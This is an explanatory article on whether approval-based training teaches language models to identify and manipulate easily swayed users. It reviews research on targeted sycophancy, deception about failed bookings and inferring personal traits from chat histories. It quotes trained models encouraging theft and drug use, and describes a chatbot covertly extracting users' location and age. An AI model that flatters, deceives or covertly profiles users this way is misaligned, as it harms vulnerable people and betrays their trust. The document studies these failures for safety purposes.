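# Can language models tell which users are easy to influence, from conversation and memory?

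## What is the concern, and what must be true for it to hold?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of human writing. Companies then train the models further to give answers that get higher ratings. Some of these ratings come from users, who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. We call this approval training. The concern is that it could teach a model to tell users apart, giving honest answers to most people and flattering, misleading or harmful answers to the few who rate such answers highly.

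Suppose two people are trying to stop smoking, and after a bad week at work each asks an assistant whether one cigarette would really matter. The first wants help holding out and gives a thumbs-up to an answer that provides it. The second wants permission, so he gives a thumbs-up to "you've earned it" and a thumbs-down to advice against smoking. A model scored on these ratings does best by encouraging the first person to hold out and the second to smoke, provided it can tell them apart.

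Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used contrasts of this kind in a training experiment with simulated users. A second language model played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10. In the overspending scenario, its instructions for one group were that the user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend", and for the other group that the user "would like the chatbot to tell them not to overspend". The rest of the rating instructions were the same for both groups.

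### How approval training works

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training procedure. The model writes responses to a prompt, and one or more reward signals score them. The company then updates the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals can cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Over many prompts, the model shifts towards whatever scores well, including things nobody meant to reward.

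In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals for an update of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model became noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with or praised users when the facts, or the users' own interests, called for something else. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and blamed a combination of changes, but acknowledged that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

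One practical problem with user ratings is that most people never leave one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta handled this for its own chatbot, where only about 0.1% of the assistant's messages received a heart emoji. Meta trained a separate program, called a reward model, to predict whether a response would get a heart, and used its predictions as the score. The training set held a million examples, each containing up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest message, the response, and a label for whether the response received a heart.

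Ten turns are enough for a person to reveal what they want to hear. The predicted rating depends on the conversation as well as the response, so the same encouraging sentence can score well after one conversation and badly after another.

### Why a user's rating differs from a paid rater's

Before companies collected feedback from their users, they relied mostly on paid annotators, whom they still employ. These annotators are typically crowdworkers whom researchers screen, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). OpenAI at one point selected people who agreed with each other about 76% of the time, while Anthropic researchers observed 63% agreement among theirs. Annotators also follow written guidelines. The screening and guidelines push them towards a common standard and away from personal taste.

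More importantly, a paid rater usually judges an answer to someone else's question, so the text the model works from contains nothing about the rater. Williams and colleagues conclude that the model cannot exploit an individual rater's quirks and can only learn tricks that work on raters on average. As an example, they cite work by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which training on human feedback led models to mislead raters about factual and coding questions. But the model uses such tricks on everybody, which makes them easier to catch.

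A user, by contrast, rates the answer to their own question. The model has that question, the surrounding conversation and perhaps notes from earlier conversations, which may reveal a good deal about the person giving the rating. But some projects have had paid annotators chat with the model themselves, and those annotators reveal information about themselves just as users do.

User ratings can also go wrong for reasons that have little to do with carelessness, and Williams and colleagues list several. People like to have their views confirmed. They rate an answer straight away, before any harm from following it appears. Sometimes they can't see what the assistant did, as when it reports booking a flight but the booking failed. A few may reward bad behaviour on purpose. Not all of these problems depend on the assistant telling users apart. A false report about a booking can fool nearly any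 user, whereas encouragement to gamble pleases only some.

Han and colleagues found a related problem. Users tend not to react warmly when an assistant declines a request, even when declining is right, so the reward model sometimes gave proper refusals lower scores. Companies still have good reasons to want user ratings. The data cost them nothing extra, satisfied customers come back, and ratings could help them make an assistant that suits each person better.

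### Winning approval and changing minds

It's easy to call both smokers' more pliable cousins "susceptible" and leave it there, but the word covers two different things.

Williams and colleagues call users gameable if they "can be influenced to give positive feedback via harmful means". The smoker who wants permission is an example. Persuadability, by contrast, is how far a person's beliefs or choices move in response to a message or a conversation. Someone who opposes a new bypass but supports it after reading three paragraphs in its favour is persuadable, whether or not they give positive feedback.

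A person can easily be gameable but hardly persuadable. Suppose a man is certain that his sister owes him an apology. He rates an assistant highly if it agrees with him and poorly if it doesn't, and no argument will change his mind. His stubbornness makes his approval easy to get, because the assistant only has to repeat his view back to him. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that sycophantic answers affirm what users already believe "without requiring any change or self-reflection".

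*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports the reverse case, in which influence came without an obvious gain in approval. Participants talked with a chatbot tuned to shift moral judgements and with a control chatbot. Their judgements shifted, but they liked the persuasive chatbot no more than the control and found it no more convincing. The comparison included only 53 people, so it could have missed a modest difference in liking.

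Often the two will go together. In the version of their study that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who got the sycophantic one judged themselves about 25% more "in the right" than the others did, and they also rated its answers as better. (The study compares two groups, so part of that gap may come from the non-sycophantic model making people less sure of themselves.)

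An experiment in which a model changes people's opinions does not show that the model can identify people who reward flattery. A model could also become very good at winning users' approval without ever changing their opinions.

### Four conditions

For approval training to produce a model that singles out gameable users, four things have to be true:

1. Users differ in what wins their approval.
2. The difference leaves cues in what users write or in what the assistant has stored about them.
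3. A model can read those cues.
4. Training rewards acting on them.

A model gains from telling users apart only if some of them reward flattery more than others. Otherwise it would flatter everyone, which is ordinary sycophancy. There is some evidence that tastes differ. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to continue with, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. But this is a preference for a conversational style, and someone who enjoys a warm chatbot won't necessarily reward it for encouraging a relapse.

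Cheng and colleagues found that the effects of sycophancy in their experiments held up after they controlled for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI, and in the preprint they concluded that anyone can be susceptible. This makes it less plausible that gameable users are a small, peculiar group. But an average effect can survive such controls and still vary in size from person to person, and this one was stronger among participants with more positive attitudes towards AI.

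A model can use differences between users only if they show up in the conversation or memory. If two smokers type the same words and the assistant has no other information about either of them, no model can tell them apart. In practice, people rarely write the same thing. In one of the test messages used by Williams and colleagues, an expectant father describes his shame about smoking and his wish to quit for good. In another, a smoker going through a breakup wonders whether a few cigarettes would be so terrible. Neither mentions being gullible, but the second is looking for a particular answer, and the researchers had placed him among the users who reward it.

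Persistent memory, a product feature that carries information about a user from one conversation into later ones, keeps cues available for longer. If a user says in March that they always trust the assistant's advice, that remark could still be in the model's input in June, when they ask about something unrelated.

For the concern to hold, a model needs to "read" cues only in the sense that its answers change when a cue is present. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) show that a short remark can be enough. A customer asks an airline's assistant whether to accept a $150 voucher or a $420 refund, and adds that money is extremely tight. With no further instruction, the model recommended the refund in all 20 samples. When the airline had told it to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher. Of the 15 models tested,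 12 used a customer's distress or money troubles in this way.

That task is easier than the one a model faces in approval training, because the customer stated the weakness outright and a business had written the goal into the assistant's instructions. Not every disclosure increased exploitation, either. Across the nine openly available models in the study, customers who admitted to knowing little about the subject were exploited slightly less than customers who claimed to know it well.

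With approval training, nobody has to write such a goal, and the model doesn't need a notion of gullibility. Williams and colleagues checked this by giving their simulated users stored notes in which gameable and other users differed only in their favourite colour, red for the gameable ones and blue for the rest. The model still learned to treat the two groups differently, and it learned the harmful behaviour faster than when the notes described people as gullible. The researchers suspect that the description had made the model more careful. In the colour experiment, a preference for red was correlated with high ratings for harmful answers, and training strengthens any link of that sort, whether or not the developer or the model could put it into words. A developer who searched a model for a concept of "easy victims" might therefore find nothing, even if the model treated gameable users differently.

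Simple arithmetic can show whether training rewards acting on a cue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of users are gameable, and that they rate encouragement 9 out of 10 and honest advice 4, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and honest advice 8. A model that always gives honest advice averages 7.92, and one that always encourages averages 2.14. A model that identifies gameable users perfectly, encourages only them, and gives everyone else honest advice averages 8.02. Across all users, that is only 0.10 more than always giving honest advice, but the gain is five points in each conversation with a gameable user.

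Perfect sorting is too much to expect, so the model has to work with probabilities. Write *q* for the chance that a user is gameable given the cues, *G* for the rating points that encouragement gains with a gameable user, and *L* for the points it loses with anyone else. Encouragement pays on average when

*qG* > (1 − *q*)*L*, or equivalently *q* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

With the numbers above, *G* is 5 and *L* is 6, so *q* has to exceed about 55%. The cues must raise the model's estimate from 2% to above that threshold before harmful encouragement is worth the risk, and a vague hint won't raise it that far. If other users barely mind mild flattery, *L* is small and a much weaker cue is enough.

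Developers can also change the incentive through other rewards, since user approval is seldom the only one. Han and colleagues trained on helpfulness and safety scores alongside the predicted hearts, and gave the hearts the smallest weight or, in their most aggressive version, the same weight as safety. In the invented example, a safety penalty of more than five points on the encouraging answer would remove the incentive, as long as the safety classifier labelled the answer as harmful.

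## Does approval training teach a model to single out the users it can win over?

Approval training can teach a model to do this in simulation, as Williams and colleagues first showed in November 2024, in a paper published the next year at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users, and in one run only 2% of those users rewarded harmful encouragement. The trained model encouraged that 2% in their addictions and bad habits, and gave everyone else sensible advice. The experiment made the 2% easy to recognise, and whether real assistants could learn the same behaviour depends largely on how the model recognised them.

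### The training loop

The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers. They then repeated the following steps:

1. The model talks with simulated users. Each conversation starts from a different opening, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, wrote in advance.
2. A second language model takes the user's side and rates each answer from 1 to 10.
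3. The researchers rank the conversations by rating. They keep the top sixteenth as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad examples, and discard the rest.
4. They update the model so that it gives answers like the good examples more often and answers like the bad ones less often.
5. The updated model goes back to step 1.

They stopped training when the ratings no longer rose and studied the version with the highest ratings, since a company would probably release that one.

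In most runs the rater was another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the rater gave each one, so 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8 counted as 7.4. This let them register very small differences between answers.

Step 3 is a substitute for thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The researchers found that language models were poor at imitating users who rate answers only occasionally, so they collected a rating for everything and used only the highest and lowest. With the standard setting of 160 conversations per environment in each round, the top and bottom sixteenths give 10 good examples and 10 bad ones.

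For step 4 they used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, which Ethayarajh and colleagues published in 2024. Many training methods need pairs of answers to the same question, with a label for the better one. Users seldom provide such pairs, because they usually see one answer and press one button. KTO needs only an answer and a label of good or bad. For an answer *y* in a conversation *x*, it compares the model in training with a frozen reference copy:

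*r* = log [ *P*(*y* given *x*, in the model in training) / *P*(*y* given *x*, in the reference copy) ]

The update raises *r* if the answer is a good example, which makes the answer more likely, and lowers *r* if it's a bad one. The update shrinks once the answer has become much more or much less likely than in the reference copy, so no single example can move the model very far. The method is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose theory of how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point inspired the shape of this curve.

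KTO can train a model to respond differently to different users without a step that sorts them into types, because the input *x* includes everything in the model's context, such as notes about the user. If encouragement is a good example after some notes and a bad example after others, the update makes it more likely after the first kind and less likely after the second.

The effect also doesn't seem specific to KTO. In early experiments, the researchers trained the model only on the best conversations and got similar results, though training was slower and less reliable.

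### When every user is gameable

Williams and colleagues built four environments. In the therapy environment, a user with a problem such as gambling, theft or overspending writes to a therapy chatbot. In the booking environment, the assistant's booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error message. In the advice environment, a user wonders whether to try something risky for the first time. If they try it, the simulation gives them a good experience, and they rate later answers more highly. In the politics environment, a user with strong views asks about a contested topic and prefers answers that match those views.

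At first, every simulated user was gameable. Before training, the model behaved almost entirely properly, apart from some cases in the advice environment. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging addictions and lying about failed bookings. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy to pay for tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and told her, "You're not stealing, you're just borrowing against your future winnings."

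A model with safety training can arrive at such an answer gradually, even though the loop explores only through random variation in what the model writes. Some cautious answers are a little more indulgent than others. If those get slightly better ratings, the model becomes slightly more indulgent, and the next round of answers starts from there.

All the users wanted the same thing, so none of this is targeting yet. The researchers thought such uniformity was unrealistic for therapy, where many people would rather hear a hard truth, so they reran the therapy environment with a mix of users.

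### Two per cent of users

Each user in the therapy environment came with a short profile, labelled as the AI's memory and described in the model's instructions as notes from earlier conversations. The profile gave the user's name, age, job and relationship status, the problem and its history, and a few thought patterns and character traits.

The character traits were the main cue. For gameable users, the researchers asked Claude to write traits implying that the person was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and easy for the chatbot to convince. For the others, they asked for traits implying independence. One gameable user, a 49-year-old IT manager struggling to give up smoking, had the trait "Tends to follow suggestions without questioning". In the other group, a nurse with a lottery habit was described as seeking to improve her medical knowledge.

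With this set-up, the model learned to behave harmfully with gameable users and properly with the rest, even when gameable users made up only 2% of the population. The model treated them almost as harmfully when they were rarer. In a talk titled *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll said that the other 98% got answers that were appropriate or similar to those the model gave before training.

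To check that the traits alone could switch the behaviour, the researchers gave the model from the 2% run two cases that differed only in the character traits, and it encouraged one user and not the other. In another test, a person asked a trained model whether to try methamphetamine for the first time. The model advised against it when it had no profile, but recommended the drug when the profile described the person as dependent on the chatbot's guidance and inclined to take its words as absolute truth.

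By design, every gameable user's profile in the 2% run contained something close to a label, so the model didn't have to work out from their writing that they were gameable. The label was always in the same place, but its wording varied from user to user and no opening appeared twice in a run, so the model couldn't just memorise names or phrases.

The messages may also have hinted at which kind of user was writing. The template for generating users called for a message that implied what the person wanted from the chatbot. The IT manager asks whether it's too late for him to quit, while the nurse writes that she needs help to break free.

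The experiment is therefore good evidence that training rewards a model for acting on a clear cue, but much weaker evidence that a model can find the cue by itself.

### How a small group can steer training

When only two per cent of users are gameable, their effect on training depends on whether the researchers ranked everyone together or ranked gameable users separately to choose the eighth of conversations they kept.

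The paper doesn't make clear whether conversations were ranked all together or within smaller groups. Its pseudocode puts all conversations in one pool and takes the top and bottom. But its table of environments counts the therapy environment as 12 problems times 2, and the 2 is probably the two types of user. If the ranking took place within each of those 24 groups, conversations with gameable users were compared only with each other. The released code should settle the question.

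Suppose first that all conversations were ranked in one pool. Early in training, the model gives everyone honest advice, and gameable users rate it badly, so their conversations rank lowest. Gameable users make up 2% of the pool, and only the lowest-rated 6.25% of conversations become bad examples, so these users could supply up to 32% of the bad examples, 16 times their share of the pool. Training would then strongly discourage the model from giving honest advice to people with gullible-sounding profiles.

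If all users' ratings were compared in a single pool, fewer encouraging answers to gameable users would count as good examples. Each would have to be rated higher than most of the honest advice given to other users. Early in training, when the most indulgent answer is still fairly cautious, that might never happen.

If answers to gameable users were ranked separately, the top sixteenth would count as good in every round, even if none scored above 4 out of 10. From the start, the model would learn from a comparison between more and less indulgent answers to the same kind of person, which makes targeting much easier to learn.

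A company doesn't know which users are gameable, so it can't rank them separately. It doesn't need to, because several common training methods generate a handful of answers to the same message and compare them with each other. Indulgent answers to one person are then compared with honest answers to the same person, so the ratings of the other 98% of users don't affect the comparison.

In their post about the paper *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, the researchers suggest that the number of gameable examples matters more than their share. They point out that a language model can talk about Paris without 5% of its training data being about Paris. This is a sensible argument, and for an assistant with many millions of users, even a tiny share is a lot of people. But the researchers add that the model must be able to tell gameable users from the rest, and the share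 matters a great deal if the cue for doing so is unclear.

### Weaker cues

The researchers worried that "gullible" was too close in meaning to "gameable", so they tried four other ways of marking the two groups. In these runs, half of the users were gameable.

In the easy version, the model had no user profile, but the messages made the difference between users fairly plain. For example, two users are in an electronics shop and tempted to steal a phone. One writes that part of him wants someone to stop him, while the other writes that big corporations won't miss one phone and adds "right?" The model learned the harmful behaviour faster from these messages than from the profiles.

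The hard version also had no profile, and the messages were difficult to tell apart. One user with a gambling problem asks, "What's the harm in one more game?" Another has a system for winning the lottery and asks whether it's worth trying for a few weeks. Most people would probably guess that both want permission, but only the second was in the gameable group. The model struggled to separate the two groups when it had to answer after one message, but had no trouble when the conversation ran to two turns.

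A second turn helps because it shows how the user reacts to the chatbot's reply. The instructions for longer conversations told the simulated users what they wanted and asked them to press the chatbot for a decisive answer. A user who pushes back on cautious advice reveals more than they did in their opening message.

In the third version, gameable and other users began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by their reactions. It learned to do so, but imperfectly, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. The researchers expected these figures to change if gameable users were rarer, because a model that is unsure about a user does best to consider how common gameable users are.

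The model learned the last version, with favourite colours, faster than the one with "gullible" profiles. The mentions of red varied. One gameable user had a lucky red armband, another had a red stethoscope cover, and a third collected red children's books, so the model had to pick up what these had in common. In real data, a turn of phrase, a time of day or a hobby might play the same role as red if it happened to be more common among people who reward flattery.

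These runs are easier to compare by speed than by final level of harm, because the model that judged harm often failed to count encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful unless the profile described the user as gullible. The researchers estimate that this capped measured harm at about 85% in the versions without that description.

Models trained on real ratings have picked up incidental patterns too. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes how Meta trained its social chatbots, reports on models that predict whether a user will give a thumbs-up. The balance of positive and negative ratings differed between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the models learned to predict ratings from the kind of conversation instead of the quality of the answer. They also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns. The developers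 decided not to train the chatbots directly on these predictions.

But if every answer in a romantic role-play gets the same bonus, the bonus doesn't train the chatbot to answer differently there, so this isn't targeting. A cue produces targeting only when it changes which answer gets the higher rating, as the colour red did.

### How strong must a cue be?

Encouragement has a positive expected gain when *q*, the chance that a user is gameable, exceeds the threshold given earlier, *L* / (*G* + *L*). If the gain *G* and the loss *L* are equal, *q* has to be more than one half.

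Suppose that 200 of 10,000 users, or 2%, are gameable, and that a cue appears in 80% of them but in only 1% of the others. Then 160 gameable users show the cue, and so do 98 of the other 9,800. If the model encourages all 258 of these users, *q* is 160/258, or about 0.62, which is high enough for targeting to increase the model's expected reward.

If the cue instead appears in 5% of ordinary users, 490 of them show it alongside the 160 gameable users, and *q* falls to about 0.25. A model that acted on this cue would be wrong about three times out of four and would lose approval overall.

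In general, write *p* for the base rate, *h* for the share of gameable users who show the cue, and *f* for the share of other users who show it. Then

*q* = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

and targeting pays when

*h* / *f* > (*L* / *G*) × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

If *G* equals *L* and 2% of users are gameable, the right-hand side is 49, so a cue is worth acting on only if it is at least 49 times as common among gameable users as among everyone else. If 50% of users are gameable, the right-hand side is 1, so any cue that is more common among gameable users is worth acting on.

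We can use the version with identical openings as an example of a weak cue. The model behaved harmfully with 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others, so we can treat its harmful behaviour as a detector that flags users at those rates. The table gives *q* for this detector and for the two invented cues. These calculations are illustrative and don't measure real users.

| How often the cue appears (gameable users / others) | *q* if 2% are gameable | *q* if 10% are gameable | *q* if 50% are gameable |
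|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 1% | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 80% / 5% | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| 75% / 20% | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.79 |

When half the users are gameable, as in the researchers' mix, even a detector as poor as the one in the last row is well worth acting on. If only 2% were gameable, it would wrongly flag about 13 users for every one it flagged correctly, and acting on it would be worthwhile only if the gain from a gameable user were more than about 13 times the loss from anyone else.

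The model would not necessarily have failed at 2%, because the figures of 75% and 20% describe how it behaved after training in a population where mistakes brought little penalty. In a population with few gameable users, training would punish mistakes more, and the model might learn to wait for a much clearer sign before it encouraged anyone. It would then miss more gameable users but be right more often about the ones it picked. These runs can't show whether ordinary messages contain clear enough signs.

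The problem did not arise in the 2% run because its cue identified gameable users almost perfectly. If every gameable user has the cue and almost nobody else does, *q* is close to 1 at any base rate, which is why the harm hardly changed as gameable users became rarer. The runs with subtle cues all had plenty of gameable users. Williams and colleagues did not report a run that had both a subtle cue and few gameable users, which is probably the closest case to a real assistant.

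The real case could be easier for a model than this arithmetic suggests, for two reasons. First, several weak cues over a long conversation can add up to a strong one. Second, *L* may be small. Most people would be appalled if a chatbot told them to steal, but they may not mind a bit of unearned praise. The arithmetic therefore favours mild flattery even on weak evidence, but gross harm only when the evidence is very strong.

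### When the model can't tell users apart

Gameable users affect a model's training even if the model can't identify them. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to the other users.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, to be an empathetic listener. Simulated users talked to it about their troubles, and the reward was a score for how the user felt at the end. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of these validation-seekers from none to half, and in most runs the model wasn't told which users they were. A guess based on a user's opening message was right about 63% of the time, only modestly better than the 50% expected by chance.

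To test the trained models, the researchers used 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault. The researchers counted how often the models told a poster that they weren't in the wrong without naming anything the poster had done badly.

Before training, the model did this for 34% of the posters who were at fault, and the figure barely changed after training without any validation-seekers. It rose by 3 to 4 points for every 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in the training population. The rise was nearly as large for posters who explicitly asked to be told if they were wrong (11 points) as for posters who made no request (13 points).

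The model had become more likely to side with any poster, blameless or guilty. It could still distinguish between them, since it sided with blameless posters more often than with guilty ones by about the same margin as before.

The threshold formula helps explain this. If the model can't tell users apart, *q* stays near the base rate. About a quarter of users in this training environment's original mix sought validation, so endorsing everyone earns more reward on average if *L* is less than about a third of *G*. That seems plausible for sympathetic listening, where an undeserved "you did nothing wrong" may reduce the reward only slightly with most users. Another reason is that the model so rarely challenged anyone during training that it seldom had a chance to earn a reward for doing so.

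Zhang and colleagues then repeated the training with each user's goal stated, either in the model's instructions or in the user's first message. This time, the model largely singled out the users who wanted validation. When validation was the stated goal, it sided with the poster at least 96% of the time, whether or not the poster was at fault. When the user had some other goal, it sided with posters who were at fault less often than it had before training. This supports the main finding of Williams and colleagues with a different model, training method and kind of conversation, though again with simulated users and an obvious cue.

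Their results on arbitrary cues are less clear. In a single run, a meaningless tag that identified the type of user, much like the favourite colours, produced no targeting. But training in that run had settled into an unusual pattern of rewards, so they left open whether a cue has to be meaningful to produce targeting. The evidence for the colour result still comes from the original experiment.

Hiding information about users from the model should reduce targeting. But if the ratings still reward flattery, the model may spread some of that flattery to all users, though it would at least be easier to notice.

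### How much does the simulation prove?

An obvious weakness of the experiment is that the users weren't real. Williams and colleagues told the rating model what each user wanted to hear, so they assumed that gameable users existed. They also assumed the size of *G*, which determines how good a cue has to be. Carroll said in his talk that the researchers decided which users were gameable and gave them the matching traits.

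They reply that they never claimed most people behave this way. They wanted to show that harmful behaviour can emerge in plausible settings, and a small minority of gameable users is enough for that. They also argue that training on real people in distress would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. They cite the study by Wen and colleagues as supporting evidence from real people.

This reply is convincing that gameable users exist, since it would be surprising if fewer than one person in fifty ever rewarded a chatbot for telling them what they wanted to hear. It is less convincing that models learn to target those users, because a small minority was enough to teach targeting only when the cue identifying them was clear. The study by Wen and colleagues doesn't show targeting either, since it concerned tricks that work on evaluators in general.

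Simulated users of any kind also warrant caution, because small changes to their instructions can change the results. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) examined how well simulated users stand in for people in tests of AI agents. When the researchers added one instruction to use words like "please" and "thank you" sparingly, 11 of 18 tasks moved into a different difficulty category, although the overall success rate fell only from 50.0% to 46.7%. These were practical tasks, not ratings of advice, but the exact wording of "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision" may also affect results.

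Real people also change from day to day. An audience member at Carroll's talk asked whether a user's gameability might depend on their state, just as hunger makes bacon harder to refuse. In the simulation, this was a fixed trait, but a real smoker may want honest advice on Monday and permission to smoke on Friday night. A note in a stored profile would then be a less reliable guide than the simulation suggests, and the user's latest message a more reliable one.

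The researchers describe the planted profile partly as a substitute for what a model could learn about someone over a very long conversation. That is reasonable if long conversations do reveal who is gameable, which is an empirical question. Their runs without profiles partly answer this, but Claude wrote the user messages in those runs too, with instructions about which kind of user to portray, and such messages are probably more consistent than those of real people.

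Because an 8-billion-parameter model is small, the researchers repeated the training with three of Google's Gemma-2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour increased in all of them. They spent less effort adjusting the training for these models, so they regard the results as a lower bound. But for Gemma-2 they report the rise in harm across the environments, while the detailed 2% example comes from Llama. Even 27 billion parameters is modest by current standards. A more capable model should be better at reading cues, but it may also have had more thorough safety training, and these runs can't show which would matter more.

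The conversations were also short, with one turn in the therapy environment's main runs and two in some of the others, while real conversations with an assistant are often much longer. The researchers tried up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the models were not much more harmful than with one or two. They think this is because their method works poorly over long conversations, and they expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. Longer conversations should make targeting in particular easier, since one extra turn was enough to make the hard version easy.

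## What can a model infer about a person from what they write?

Williams and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used language models to play the users in their experiments, and in most runs the researchers chose the clues that each user would reveal, whereas real people reveal clues unintentionally. Attribute inference means working out facts that a user hasn't stated. Language models do it well for some facts, such as the country a person lives in, and poorly for others, including most of what psychologists measure as personality.

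### From a stray remark to a city

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, used 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments written between 2012 and early 2016. The researchers read every profile themselves and noted what they could tell about the person's age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, place of birth and current location. They then gave the comments to nine language models and asked for up to three guesses about each attribute.

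One of their examples, which they invented to protect the real writers, is a complaint about a nasty intersection on the way to work, where the writer says, "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, guessed Melbourne. A hook turn is a traffic manoeuvre that drivers use in Melbourne and in few other places, and somebody who always gets stuck waiting for one on a commute probably lives in the city. Most readers wouldn't know where hook turns are used, but "hook turn" and "Melbourne" probably appear together many times in the model's training data, which covers a large part of the internet.

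GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' label 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. It was most accurate on sex (97.8%) and least accurate on income (62.5%), with location at 86.2% and age at 78.3%. Meta's smaller Llama 2 models were less accurate, with 51% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 66% for the 70-billion version. Labelling took the researchers about 112 hours, and they estimate that a model does the same work about 240 times faster and at a hundredth of the cost. Paying people to read every user's messages for clues would be too expensive, but an assistant already processes those messages.

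The 85% measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers, who could also see the names of the forums and look things up for the hardest cases. The people who wrote the posts never confirmed the readers' conclusions. The figure is also not the share of all personal attributes that GPT-4 can work out, because the researchers picked forums where people were likely to reveal such things and scored the models only on attributes they had been able to label with reasonable confidence. They had usable labels for 1,066 of a possible 4,160 attributes (eight for each of 520 people), or about a quarter.

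In *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) addressed the problem of unconfirmed labels by using fictional people. They wrote 300 profiles with GPT-4's help, had language models post 7,823 comments in character, and reached the same conclusions with 18 models. But they told the models to write comments that strongly reflected the profiles, and kept only the labels that a human checker could confirm from the comments. The dataset is therefore a fair test of which models are better at inference, but it doesn't show how much ordinary writing reveals.

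A chatbot can also draw out personal information by asking questions. Staab and colleagues told GPT-4 to act as a friendly conversation partner while secretly trying to find out where the user lived and their age and sex. After each message, the chatbot updated private notes on what it had learned and chose another harmless-looking question. GPT-4 also played the users, with instructions not to reveal these facts, because the researchers thought a test on real people would be ethically problematic. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot guessed 59.2% of the attributes correctly. It was right about sex 67.9% of the time, which is not much better than chance. Its 60.3% for location is more impressive because there are so many possible places.

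### Real ChatGPT histories

People write differently to an assistant than to strangers on a forum. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and compared a model's guesses with the volunteers' recorded age, gender and country. About a third of the messages contained personal information, most often about work, education or habits. Direct statements of age or gender made up less than 2% of the personal information the researchers found.

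The inference test used 1,057 people. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, first identified the messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, and those messages were removed. The same model then guessed each user's attributes from the remaining messages, starting with the first 5% of the history and increasing to all of it.

The researchers report the results as F1 scores, which combine two kinds of accuracy. For women, precision is the share of users the model calls women who really are women, which was 0.76. Recall is the share of the actual women whom the model calls women, which was only 0.50. F1 is

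2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

or about 0.6 in this case. The formula pulls the score towards the lower of the two numbers, so a model can't do well by calling almost everyone a woman, or by naming only the few women it is sure of. The researchers worked out a separate F1 for each group and averaged them, giving larger groups more weight.

| Attribute | Language model | Conventional classifier | Always guessing the largest group |
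|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

The score for age is the least impressive because the language model barely beat a conventional classifier, a program that looks for patterns in a fixed set of measurements of the text.

Country was the easiest to infer, partly because some users' language almost identifies it. Nearly everyone in this group who writes to ChatGPT in Portuguese is Brazilian. It's also unclear how many place names were left in the messages. Zaman and Garimella write in their introduction that they removed named entities, but in their methods section they describe the search for names as part of a separate count, and location isn't on the list of statements they filtered out. Some of the 0.86 may therefore come from users who mentioned where they were.

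When the model got a user's gender or country right and kept it right, it needed a median of only the first 5% of the user's history, the smallest portion the researchers tried. For age, the median was 70%. Some of the early correct answers about gender may have been default guesses rather than inferences. A model that guesses "man" until the text indicates otherwise will be right about every man from the first message. The figures suggest that this happened to some extent, because the median was 5% for men and 20% for women.

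### Whom the model gets wrong

The model guessed gender correctly for about 76% of the users in the study, while calling every user a man would have been right for 66%. It recognised half of the 360 women and took 165 for men. It didn't guess the right age group for any of the 59 users aged 45 or over. It placed three quarters of the Nigerians in the right country but only about half of the Pakistanis, and it took many of the others for Americans or Britons.

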